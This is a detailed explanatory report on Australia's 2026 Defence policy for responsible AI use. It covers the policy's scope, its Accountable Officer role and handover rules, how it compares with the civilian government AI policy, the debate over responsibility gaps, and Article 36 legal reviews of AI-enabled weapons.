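# Australia's 2026 Defence Policy on the Responsible Use of AI

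## What the policy is and what it covers

Australia's Department of Defence published its 11-page *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. The policy sets out how the department and the armed forces may develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The document gives no day or month, but Cyber Daily, in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026), reported the release on 19 March. The policy applies to both office software and weapons, and Defence intends to use it to carry out pledges on military AI that Australia made with other states in 2023 and 2024. Defence says it needs a policy because AI has become part of strategic competition and because the armed forces will not benefit from AI without public trust.

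The policy sets three requirements. First, Defence must comply with Australian law and the country's international obligations when it uses AI. Second, it must follow five principles: an individual must be accountable for each use of AI, Defence must consider the effects on people, the technology must be explainable, it must be reliable and secure, and its designers must try to reduce unintended bias and harm. Third, Defence must apply proportionate controls, which means the amount of testing, training and oversight depends on the risk of the particular use.

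"Defence" means the Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), so the term covers civil servants as well as the army, navy and air force. Their international obligations include human rights law and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and is set out mainly in the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols. These laws already bound Australia before March 2026 and would still bind it if Defence withdrew the policy. The policy adds principles, controls and arrangements for complying with the law, chiefly the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for each AI capability at its current stage.

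### What counts as AI

Defence uses the definition of AI that the Australian Government has adopted generally, issued in 2023 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues an explicit or implicit objective and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems may differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

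The key word in the OECD definition is "infers". A payroll program that applies a formula someone typed in does not infer, so it is not AI. A model trained on past satellite images to pick out ships is AI, as is a chatbot that drafts a briefing. Some older weapons are harder to classify because they act with a great deal of autonomy but do very little that anyone would call inference. A ship's close-in gun, for example, can track an incoming missile and fire at it by fixed rules once the crew has switched it to automatic. Whether such a gun meets the OECD definition is arguable, and Defence attached no military examples that would settle the question. The doubt matters little for weapons law, since Australia must review every new weapon for lawfulness whether or not it contains AI. It matters more for the five principles, which Defence wrote for AI.

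The policy explicitly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Defence leaves the term undefined, which usefully allows the coverage to change with the technology. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (May 2026) warns about the policy's effect on electronic warfare but rates this inclusion as more forward-looking than many allied equivalents. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) describes the policy's range as chatbots to frontier models, though many chatbots run on frontier models. A clerk and a targeting cell could in principle use the same model, and the risk would depend almost entirely on the task they gave it. This is a good reason to base controls on the consequences of use instead of the type of software.

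### Stages, uses and bodies

Defence applies the policy at all six stages of the technology life cycle: research, design, development, deployment, use and decommissioning. The life cycle concerns AI "for use by Defence", wording that applies regardless of who builds the system.

Within those stages, the policy covers "warfighting and enabling functions". Enabling functions support fighting, and include logistics, maintenance, personnel and finance. The policy also covers any capability that AI supports, so it applies to an old radar with a new AI component, even though people wouldn't normally call the radar an AI system.

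Defence lists six kinds of use that it is investigating:

- making sense of growing volumes of data, to improve strategic, operational and tactical decisions
- taking over dangerous, repetitive or expensive tasks
- protecting Defence systems and platforms from cyber threats
- optimising logistics and maintenance
- processing threat data quickly enough to help protect forces
- "trusted autonomy" that makes military effects more accurate, longer-lasting or safer for Defence's own personnel

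The last item is closest to weapons, since "effects" in military usage include the use of force. The list is a statement of interest. It does not identify any system already in service or show how much AI the ADF uses today. Croft, in *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits*, reported that the ADF plans for AI to support decisions while human staff make "the final button press". That goes further than the policy, which makes human judgement central but has no clause reserving the last step for a person in every case. Defence also mentions machines teaming with other machines as a possible arrangement.

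The policy is mandatory for the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, which manages the programme to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Within the department, it expressly covers the Defence Intelligence Organisation, which assesses foreign military developments, and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation, which produces intelligence from imagery and mapping.

### The Australian Signals Directorate

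The policy does not cover a third intelligence agency in the defence portfolio, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which collects foreign signals intelligence, advises on cyber security and conducts offensive cyber operations overseas. Defence's only explanation is that ASD applies its own ethical AI framework.

That framework is three years older than the policy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Signals Directorate* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023) commits the agency to AI that is lawful and appropriate, enables human decision-making, is reliable and secure, is accurate and fair, and is accountable, transparent and explainable. Most of these commitments have counterparts in Defence's five principles. Defence has no transparency principle, though it does require that people be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs. The Directorate, although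 a secret agency, does have one, but immediately qualifies it by the need to protect "sensitive equities", meaning its sources, methods and operations.

ASD also describes its oversight more concretely. Within the agency, a Data, Technology and Infrastructure Committee makes senior decisions on data and technology, and an Operational Compliance Committee helps ensure compliance, including with the AI principles. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a watchdog with the powers of a standing royal commission, and the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security provide external oversight. ASD has committed to giving the parliamentary committee an annual submission on the development of its AI-based intelligence capabilities, and to keeping people involved in significant or difficult decisions that rely on AI. Both commitments followed from a government-wide review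 of intelligence law. The Inspector-General and the parliamentary committee also oversee Defence's own intelligence agencies, but the 2026 policy does not commit those agencies to an annual submission on AI.

The two regimes can both apply to the same piece of work. ASD supports ADF operations, and the uses of AI it describes include analysing threat data to protect ADF platforms and combining many sources to speed up decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate's current web page, *Ethical AI in ASD*, extends the agency's principle on human decision-making to its "customers" as well as its workforce, so that both should be able to make informed decisions from what an AI system produces. When a commander acts on an ASD product made with the help of AI, ASD's framework covers that AI and the Defence policy covers any AI the ADF then applies to the product, but the policy has no provision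 for how the two sets of rules fit together.

### The gap left by the civilian policy

For a year and a half before March 2026, Australia had a general policy on AI in government that did not cover Defence. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the government's adviser on digital strategy and standards, brought in the *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* on 1 September 2024. It binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth itself. The Department of Defence is one of them and would have been bound without an exception. The policy excludes AI in the defence portfolio and also excludes the national intelligence community, a statutory group that includes ASD and Defence's two intelligence organisations (Digital Transformation Agency, 2024). Both exceptions therefore covered those three agencies. The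 carve-out was prominent from the start, and Brookes's report on the launch, *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, opened with it.

The Defence policy fills that gap, as The Conversation notes, in that Defence now has its own AI policy, but the policy does not adopt the civilian obligations. The civilian policy has meanwhile expanded. Version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) confirmed that the exceptions for the defence portfolio and the intelligence community remain. The agency's *Implementation* (2025) allows the excepted bodies to adopt elements of the civilian policy voluntarily where this would not compromise national security. Both policies use the OECD definition of AI but impose different requirements.

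Each civilian agency must designate one or more accountable officials, who answer for carrying out the policy across the agency. Each "in-scope" use of AI must also have an accountable use-case owner within twelve months of version 2.0 taking effect, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*. The use-case rules apply only to in-scope uses, which are those that meet criteria in an appendix to the policy.

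The Defence policy's Accountable Officer has a similar title to the civilian accountable official but is closer to the civilian use-case owner. Both are responsible for a particular application, and in both systems that responsibility can change hands over the application's life. The Defence policy has no exact equivalent of the civilian accountable official. Defence governs AI through its Defence AI Centre, which dates from 2024, but no individual is accountable under the policy for the policy's implementation across the organisation.

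The agency must also keep a register of in-scope uses and send it to the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* requires the register to include at least what the AI does and why, its type and life-cycle stage, the owner's name, and the risk rating before and after mitigation. When an agency decides to deploy a use with an inherently high risk, its accountable official must tell the DTA and explain how the agency arrived at the rating. This notice is meant to help government develop mitigations and keep an overall view, and does not give the DTA a veto.

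Version 2.0 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying an in-scope AI use case, have a process for handling AI incidents, give all staff basic AI training, and provide a way for staff and the public to report safety concerns. Each agency must also publish a statement on its approach to AI and review it at least yearly. Information Age (2026) reported that dozens of agencies missed the February 2025 deadline for these statements. By July 2026, according to the DTA, every agency required to publish one had done so, and 21 others had published one voluntarily.

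A public AI transparency statement is optional for the defence portfolio, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements*. Defence Housing Australia, which provides homes for military families and is not among the bodies in the Defence policy, has published one. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* commits it to using AI ethically, being accountable and protecting privacy.

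One central requirement does apply to Defence. The government's AI Plan for the Australian Public Service, released in November 2025, required every non-corporate Commonwealth entity to appoint a Chief AI Officer by 30 June 2026. The defence exception in the civilian AI policy does not affect this requirement because it comes from the plan. The Department of Finance's *A new leadership role for a new era of public service* lists appointments at the Department of Defence, the Australian Submarine Agency and ASD.

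The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, describes the Chief AI Officer's job as driving adoption, while the accountable official manages risk and sets the boundaries within which the Chief AI Officer works. Finance compares the two roles to an accelerator and a brake and prefers that different people hold them. The central rules require Defence to have a Chief AI Officer but leave it to devise its own way of managing AI risk, so the content of its own policy matters more than it would for a civilian department.

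| Matter | Civilian agencies | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for carrying out the policy | One or more accountable officials, whose names go to the DTA | No individual post; governance through the Defence AI Centre |
| Who answers for one system | Accountable use-case owner | Accountable Officer for the present life-cycle stage |
| Records | Register of in-scope uses, sent to the DTA every six months | No register; written record of each system's risks, limitations, controls and changes of Accountable Officer |
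| Before deployment | Impact assessment of each in-scope use | Controls proportionate to risk, which the Accountable Officer documents and accepts |
| Public statement | Compulsory, with at least a yearly review | Voluntary |
| Training | Basic AI training for all staff | Training for users, in proportion to risk |
| Chief AI Officer | Compulsory under the public service AI plan | Compulsory under the same plan |

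The civilian regime clearly requires more reporting to outsiders. Defence's policy has a wider scope, because its three requirements apply to all AI for Defence's use and not only to uses that pass a threshold. It also covers weapons, which the civilian policy doesn't need to address. Which regime controls risk better depends on how Defence applies its broad wording, and that is harder for outsiders to judge without a register or an annual public statement.

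### Legal standing

The document is a departmental policy, not a statute, and it creates no offence. Defence can amend it without legislation and expects to do so as AI and government policy change, but has set no date for a review.

Some of the policy's clauses restate law that already binds Defence, so anyone who ignores them may break that law. The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and officials delegate authority under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, which governs how federal bodies manage resources and account for their performance. Other clauses are Defence's own, such as the five principles and the duty to document each change of Accountable Officer. Many of these use the word "must", but their force comes from the department's authority over its own people.

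Orders and doctrine would normally translate such clauses into working instructions. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls the document "the right policy" but reports that the doctrine needed to turn its principles into an operational standard is still under review. The article is about targeting, where a soldier may have seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's software and needs to know what standard applies.

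The policy does not mention contractors, although much military technology comes from industry. It covers a company's product if Defence is going to use it, but its duties fall on "Defence personnel" and "Defence officials". Defence defines neither term, so it is unclear whether those duties apply to a contractor who works inside a Defence team. The safest reading is that the policy requires Defence to get what it needs from a supplier, such as test results or an account of a model's limits, and leaves the supplier's own obligations to the contract. The rules for government purchasing in general are more explicit. *AI in Government*, a March 2026 briefing from the Department of Finance, records that suppliers must now disclose any planned use of AI when they respond to a request for a quote. Finance was also amending standard contract terms to make clear that contractors remain fully responsible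 for their services whether or not they used generative AI.

The policy does not define a breach, set a penalty for one, or include a procedure for reporting one. It does provide for reviews after incidents, and it requires Accountable Officers to report on how they detect and reduce the risks of bias and unintentional harm. Both provisions deal with systems that go wrong, so neither would apply to a team that skipped the required paperwork for a system that worked well. Defence personnel are still subject to the ordinary discipline of the public service and the armed forces, but the policy does not connect its terms to that discipline.

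Parts of the policy, which carries a 2025 copyright line, were already out of date when Defence released it. Defence aligned its principles with the 2024 version of the civilian AI policy. Version 2.0 had replaced that version three months earlier and introduced use-case owners, registers and compulsory impact assessments. The introduction also bases its account of Australia's security on the 2024 National Defence Strategy, the government's main statement of defence priorities, which the government replaced in April 2026, about a month after the policy appeared. This has little practical effect, because the clause on the policy's purpose refers to the National Defence Strategy without a year, so it can apply to the new one, and none of the three requirements depends on the 2024 strategy.

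## Who is accountable for an AI system, and how accountability is handed over

The Department of Defence's policy requires every AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is "specifically accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions". The role belongs to whoever is accountable for the capability at its current stage, so several people will hold it over a system's life. Everyone else who works on the system answers for their own contribution, and nobody can shift accountability to the technology. The policy's part on lawfulness defines the role and covers delegation and the transfer of accountability, and its part on proportionate controls adds duties on risk, training and human control.

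### Who can hold the role

A footnote gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of suitable appointments. A design authority approves a system's technical design. The other two titles come from the way Defence plans and buys equipment. The First Principles Review, an earlier reform plan, recommended that capability managers act as sponsors and be clearly accountable for delivering projects on time and on budget (Australian Department of Defence, 2022).

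The footnote was out of date within four months. The Australian Department of Defence's *Rebuilding Defence Capability* (2026) describes a reform, begun on 1 July 2026, that is retiring the capability manager and dividing the work among three roles. A Capability Sponsor owns each project until the government approves it. The Vice Chief of the Defence Force is the sponsor for the land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. A Lead Delivery Agency then delivers the project, and a Capability Operator, usually the chief of the army, navy or air force, accepts the equipment into service and runs it. Defence can treat the holders of these roles as Accountable Officers, since the footnote only gives examples.

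The posts are very broad. Even before the reform, one director general was Capability Sponsor for the transport fleet, pilot training, airbases, cyber warfare and several other areas, according to a speaker's biography from the Royal Australian Air Force (2023). AI may also be a small part of what the officer oversees. Turillazzi found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that Defence largely pays for AI through the same programmes that fund connectivity, data infrastructure and command systems. An officer at this level cannot know each model's weaknesses and will depend on what subordinates write down.

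The reform also complicates the idea of having one accountable official at a time. Its chart of responsibilities for capability projects in general gives the title "Accountable Officer" to two parties once equipment is in service. The delivery agency is accountable for sustainment and disposal, and the Capability Operator for setting sustainment priorities. This split may work well for spare parts, but for an AI model that needs regular retraining, Defence would have to decide which of the two is the Accountable Officer under the AI policy.

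A larger problem will arise on 1 July 2027, when the Defence Delivery Group leaves the department and becomes the Defence Delivery Agency. The group was established on 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Rebuilding Defence capability to keep Australians safe* (2026). It buys most military AI, but the policy will not cover it after the change unless Defence amends the list of bodies the policy applies to.

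The policy does not require Defence to publish who its Accountable Officers are. Civilian departments are more open about their agency-wide accountable officials, though those officials have a different job. In a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, the agriculture department names the position that holds the role and the one that held it before.

### What the officer must do and pass on

The Accountable Officer must document and accept an AI technology's risks, limitations and controls. The officer must also ensure that the system has a suitable control model, which is how people interact with it and control it, and that users are trained in proportion to the risk. The officer must monitor, address and report on how Defence detects and reduces unintended bias and harm. The policy gives the officer no express power to suspend a system, so that power has to come from the officer's ordinary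 position.

Before transferring responsibility, the outgoing officer must explain the risks, limitations and controls to the successor, including what the control model does and where it falls short. Defence must also document the transfer. Since every Accountable Officer has to accept the risks, the successor presumably must accept them anew and cannot rely on the predecessor's acceptance. The policy does not specify what happens if the successor refuses, what form the record takes or how long Defence must keep it.

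It can also be unclear when a handover is due. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Opinio Juris, June 2026) notes that the word "lifecycle" has spread through technical frameworks, procurement guidance and safety engineering, but argues that people disagree about what it means. Defence's own documents use "design" and "development" in different senses. In the AI policy, they are stages in the life of a technology. In the 2026 capability system, "design" means planning the future force and "development" means refining options and business cases for the government. A model could therefore be in service with another country's forces while Defence's project to buy it was still in "development".

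### Delegation

Accountable Officers may delegate authority and responsibility through the chain of command under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013 and Defence's own policies and doctrine. They must document any delegation. The Act gives each federal body an "accountable authority", which for the Department of Defence is its Secretary. This office is separate from the policy's Accountable Officer. Section 110 lets the accountable authority delegate powers in writing and give the delegate written directions, which the delegate must follow, according to the text on the legal database AustLII.

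The secretary of the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources (2020), for example, delegated powers to whoever held certain positions "from time to time", up to set approval thresholds. When someone left, the next person in the position acquired the powers automatically. The AI policy goes further by requiring that a new Accountable Officer receive an account of the system's risks.

The Act deals with public money and resources, so the authority to approve buying a targeting tool can come from it, but the authority to use force comes through military command. Under the policy, delegating either kind of authority does not change the Accountable Officer's accountability. If the chief of the air force lets a squadron commander decide which flights use an AI tool, the commander is accountable for those decisions and the chief is still accountable for the tool. Without this rule,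 a senior officer could accept a risky system and then pass accountability for the consequences to whoever operated it.

### An invented example

Suppose Defence develops a tool that recognises vehicles in video from an unarmed surveillance drone, and an analyst checks each vehicle it marks. The tool and its history are invented, and the match between stages and roles is inferred from the July 2026 reform.

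| Step | Accountable Officer | Records that should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Design authority | Known limits, such as training images only from dry, open country; the proposed control model |
| Acquisition, before government approval | Capability Sponsor | Transfer from research; the sponsor's acceptance of the risks |
| Acquisition, after approval | Head of the Lead Delivery Agency | Transfer from the sponsor; test results; remaining faults |
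| Service | Capability Operator | Transfer from acquisition; acceptance of risks and controls; user training; delegations to units |
| Software update | Probably still the Capability Operator | What changed; new tests; revised limits; a new acceptance |
| Retirement | Head of the delivery agency or the Capability Operator | Any transfer; final list of faults; what became of the model and its data |

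Defence could add some of these records to documents it already uses. Under the new capability system, the sponsor, the operator and the head of the delivery agency jointly sign a Requirements and Acquisition Agreement at each decision point. The operator and the delivery agency also sign a sustainment agreement before equipment enters service. Neither agreement would be enough alone, because a joint signature does not identify the one official accountable for the AI.

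Accountability is hardest to settle when the software is updated. For example, the supplier might retrain the model to work over tropical forest, and the model might then start to confuse civilian lorries with military ones. The policy's rule on transfers does not apply because the tool is still in use, but the Capability Operator accepted only the old model's risks. Since controls must be in place at every stage, the sensible reading is that the duty to document and accept risks applies again with each significant update. The policy does not state this or define what counts as significant.

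If another project reuses the model from a retired system, the model's faults carry over, so the next Accountable Officer needs the retired system's record.

### Three meanings of "accountable"

Suppose the analyst misses one of the tool's errors and another unit attacks a civilian lorry. Several people may be "accountable" in different senses.

The policy deals mainly with officials answering for AI systems inside the department. The Capability Operator would have to explain why Defence accepted the updated tool, what tests it passed and whether the analysts knew its limits. An official can be accountable in this sense without having done anything wrong, much as a minister answers to parliament for a department's mistakes.

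Liability under military discipline or criminal law depends on personal fault. The Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 makes it an offence for a member to perform a duty negligently, so an officer who ignored the test results might face a charge. A war crime generally requires more, such as intention or recklessness. If the analyst and the attacking unit made honest mistakes, perhaps nobody committed a crime. The policy does not change what a prosecutor must prove.

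Command responsibility is a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish breaches by subordinates. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command or control. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power. Australia's Criminal Code has its own version for war crimes, which applies to a military commander only if the commander knew about the crimes or was reckless about them.

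This doctrine fits AI poorly because it depends on a breach by a subordinate, and software is not a subordinate. Nor does a Capability Sponsor or the head of a delivery agency normally command the soldiers who use the tool. The policy mentions neither article, but its records could still matter at a trial. If a handover document included a warning that the tool misidentified lorries, and the commander knew that subordinates were attacking based on its output without checking, the document would help to prove what the commander knew.

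Public statements can blur these meanings. Veñegas's *From hardware to algorithms* introduced an August 2026 interview with Defence's chief data officer and an AI strategist as an account of "keeping commanders accountable for outcomes". The policy assigns accountability for outcomes to the Accountable Officer, who may be an administrator in Canberra with no part in the operation. The commander and the Accountable Officer can both be accountable, but an inquiry would need to ask them different questions.

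### The responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and it is hard to blame any person fairly. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap. Sparrow reasoned that programmers cannot foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, commanders cannot control its choices, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

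More recently, Chateigner (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* that an accountability gap exists even when people remain involved, because responsibility spreads across designers, operators and policymakers, while international humanitarian law presupposes a capacity for judgement that current AI lacks. Chateigner proposes named accountability roles, which Defence now has in some form, along with audits against undisclosed benchmarks, tiered deployment thresholds and a NATO evaluation standard. Chateigner considered what these measures would have done in eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025, and concluded that each addressed a type of failure but none was enough alone. This judgement about what might have happened is weaker evidence than a trial of the measures would be, but it suggests that an Accountable Officer without independent testing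 would miss some failures.

One reply is that no gap exists, because humans have always been responsible. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, holds that a commander remains accountable however automated the system is. It also recognises that, under this position, an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they did not really control. Its preferred model is delegation with an independent check. For example, Australian artillery units let a computer calculate firing data, but someone verifies the result by hand against maps and safety traces before the guns fire.

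Other writers accept that fault may be spread across many people and propose ways to assign responsibility anyway. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and the civilian and military chain of command can share responsibility for an autonomous weapon. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations by such weapons even when no individual is at fault. Existing law partly supports this, since Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), an essay in Ethics & International Affairs, Elke Schwarz agrees that responsibility in war is human but objects to how the whole debate is framed. Schwarz thinks people should ask whether these weapons are leading to a more violent future before they ask how to make them lawful.

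Defence has closed the gap for administrative purposes by deciding in advance who will answer for a system, which is useful because an inquiry will know where to start. This does not settle whether the official deserves blame, which will often depend on how much control they had. It is fair to hold an officer responsible if they received an honest record, had time to test the system and could refuse it. An officer who inherited a model under pressure to deploy it is much closer to a crumple zone, taking the blame for something they had little control over. The policy treats both officers alike. An article in The Strategist raises the concern that this will deter officials from fielding systems that learn.

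### Where the mechanism is weakest

When many people contribute to one failure, the policy makes each of them accountable for their own part and the current Accountable Officer accountable for the outcome, but it doesn't explain how the two relate. In the lorry case, the research team, the supplier, the testers, the analyst and the Capability Operator might all have acted reasonably on what they knew. Ian Langford, a columnist for the defence magazine DTR (2026), sees the same danger in the July reforms generally, warning that organisations can manage each stage of a capability efficiently while no one is accountable for the final result. The Australian Department of Defence's reform report traces a long-standing lack of clear senior accountability through reviews in 2003 and 2008.

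Contractors create a different problem because an Accountable Officer must be a Defence official, so accountability for a company's product always ends up with someone who did not build it. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before deployment. If a company developed a product for other customers, no Accountable Officer would have existed during research and design, and the first one would have no predecessor to explain the risks. This may become common, because the 2026 reform requires Defence to consider an off-the-shelf option for every capability and to give a strong justification for leaving one out.

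The remedy has to come through procurement. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI. Defence could, for instance, require suppliers to disclose known failures and give notice before changing a model. It would still need people who can understand what suppliers disclose, and SIPRI reports that militaries are short of staff who know AI well.

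Handing over accountability is harder still when the system belongs to an ally, because Australia cannot oblige a foreign official to write a handover record. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited a special issue of the Australian Army Journal on military AI, list allocating responsibility across national boundaries among the challenges of AUKUS, Australia's technology partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) considers two NATO members that operate the same autonomous system but have different thresholds for permitting a lethal action. Oktenli asks whose threshold applies and who is accountable when the two states disagree, and proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before they field the system. Australia is not a NATO member, but it would face the same question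 with any system it shared with an ally. The policy makes an Australian official accountable for Defence's use of the AI but has no rule for a decision that two countries share.

Military officers often change posts every two or three years, while a major project can last much longer. Under the policy, former Accountable Officers remain accountable for the decisions they made. Handover records help by preserving what each officer knew at the time. But Defence has few ways to enforce accountability against someone who has left. For example, it can find that a former public servant breached the public service code of conduct, but it cannot impose a sanction.

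The policy sets no consequence for people still in their posts who fail in the role, so any penalty must come from other rules. The Australian Government's *Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013* requires all officials to act with care and diligence, honestly and for a proper purpose, according to the section list on AustLII. It also has a section on officials who come under the Public Service Act, whose code of conduct allows penalties from a reprimand to dismissal. A missing handover record might breach these duties, but someone would have to show that a careful official would have made one. Defence could make a breach easier to prove for military personnel by putting the record-keeping duties into a general order, because a member of the forces who disobeys such an order commits an offence.

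## Legal review of weapons that use AI

The Accountable Officer for a weapon has to deal with law that does not apply to office software. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the Protocol to check whether every new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. Roughly, a means of warfare is the equipment that forces fight with, and a method is how they use it. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, it must determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited", according to the text reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

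The Protocol or any other international rule that binds a state may prohibit a weapon, so two allies can review the same weapon in good faith and reach different conclusions. Australia has joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States has joined neither. An American finding that a weapon is lawful therefore does not establish that it is lawful for Australia.

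Article 36 governs weapons, not individual strikes. A rifle passes review easily, but a soldier can still commit a crime with it. Other rules govern each attack, and a legal officer helps the commander apply them. A 2002 Australian government paper to the UN weapons talks describes that officer preparing a legal profile of the target area. Reviewing a weapon and advising on attacks are harder to separate when the weapon is autonomous, meaning that it selects and engages targets without human intervention. Some of the judgement that a soldier would have exercised during the attack now depends on the weapon's design, so the reviewing lawyer has to ask whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians where Defence expects to use it.

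### How Australia conducts a review

Australia described its review procedure to other governments in 2018 in *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, a paper for the UN talks. The Australian Department of Defence has also released an internal instruction, *Legal Services in Defence* (2020), under freedom of information law, with most of it blacked out. The instruction required Defence personnel to involve the department's own lawyers, Defence Legal, whenever they studied, developed, adopted or acquired a new or "materially modified" weapon. Contractors had the same duty if their contract included it. The duty applied at every point where a project needed formal approval to continue, and no such weapon could enter service without a legal review.

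The project therefore makes the request, and the legal advice comes from within the department. Some other countries use a committee. According to an ICRC fact sheet, the committee's members usually come from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry, and its decisions can sometimes be appealed.

The lawyers test a weapon against the Protocol's rules on unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate weapons, proportionality, precautions in attack and damage to the environment, according to the papers that Defence released with the instruction. The papers also list treaties, from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, on small explosive bullets, to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. None of them deals specifically with AI or autonomous weapons, so the lawyers have to apply general rules to such weapons.

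The evidence needed for a legal review depends on the weapon, and the ICRC encourages states to draw on military, legal, medical and environmental experts. For an AI system, much of this evidence is technical, and the company that built the system may hold most of it. A guide to ethical AI published by the Australian Department of Defence suggests that the contractor should write a plan when a programme's ethical risk exceeds a set threshold. The plan should show how the software will meet Defence's legal and ethical requirements, and Defence can then use it in its Article 36 review. The method behind the guide carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's views, so it is better evidence of what Defence's researchers thought useful than of what project teams do.

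A review can clear a weapon, clear it with conditions, or find that its normal use would be unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), by the lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, argues that a finding of unlawfulness should override any advice in favour of the weapon. After a favourable finding, officials can still reject the weapon on operational, technical or ethical grounds. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the Australian government promised not to deploy any capability that it cannot use in line with its international obligations. But Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom check how Defence reviewed a particular weapon.

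### What the 2026 clause adds

The AI policy's one paragraph on weapons restates the Article 36 duty, which already bound Australia, and adds that Defence personnel must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. They must do this to find out "whether and at what stage/s" a review is necessary.

The 2026 clause refines a working system of legal review. The 2020 instruction had already told staff to involve lawyers. Its stated end date was July 2023, but Defence kept reviewing weapons after that. An episode page of the podcast Responsible Bytes links to an ADF guide to Article 36 reviews, and Australia's 2025 submission describes the reviews as current practice, "including where enabled by AI".

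The refinement is still useful in three ways. The earliest opportunity may come well before a project's first formal gate, for instance when a research team connects an image classifier to a weapon, and a lawyer who joins then can ask for a design change while it is still cheap. The clause also applies to "AI in a weapon system" whether or not the weapon is new or the modification is material. A team that adds a recognition model to a missile already in service has to get advice even if it thinks the change is too small to matter. The plural in "stage/s" also allows for more than one review of the same system.

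The wording also has weaknesses. The duty to seek advice falls on "Defence personnel" in general, so it is unclear who has failed if nobody does so. The Department of Defence could have given this duty to the Accountable Officer. The clause does not require people to record or follow the advice, although ignoring advice that a review was necessary would probably put Australia in breach of the treaty.

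The policy also paraphrases Article 36 loosely. The treaty requires a state to determine whether a weapon's use would be *prohibited* in some or all circumstances, while the policy describes the aim as ensuring that use "in some, or all circumstances, is lawful". Read literally, the policy's test is met by a weapon that is lawful in only some circumstances, which is true of almost any weapon. An autonomous gun that cannot recognise civilians, for example, would pass if it were lawful to use against warships in an empty sea. Under the treaty's test, lawyers would also have to identify the circumstances in which using the gun is unlawful. Australia used almost the same phrase in its 2025 submission, which suggests a drafting habit rather than an attempt to narrow the duty. The treaty prevails in any case, but staff who read only the policy could apply the easier test.

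### Whether the reviews set Australia apart

Other countries also conduct Article 36 reviews, although The Conversation's March 2026 article on the policy treats Australia's commitment to them as distinctive. The United Kingdom is also bound by Article 36, and the UK government (2016) published an account of its process, describing the reviews as an assurance to its troops, public and allies that British weapons are lawful. In 2015 it held a forum at which states compared their methods. SIPRI's (2017) compendium of national procedures covers nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and New Zealand.

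The United States, Australia's main ally, differs from it more in law than in practice. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that it reviews weapons under national policy without conceding that a treaty or custom obliges it to, and that Israel does the same. The United States could therefore drop the requirement by changing its own policy, which Australia could not do. This difference dates from Australia's acceptance of the Protocol, not from the 2026 policy. Devitt and Copeland (2021) already described a national commitment to Article 36 reviews in *Australia's approach to AI governance in security and Defence*.

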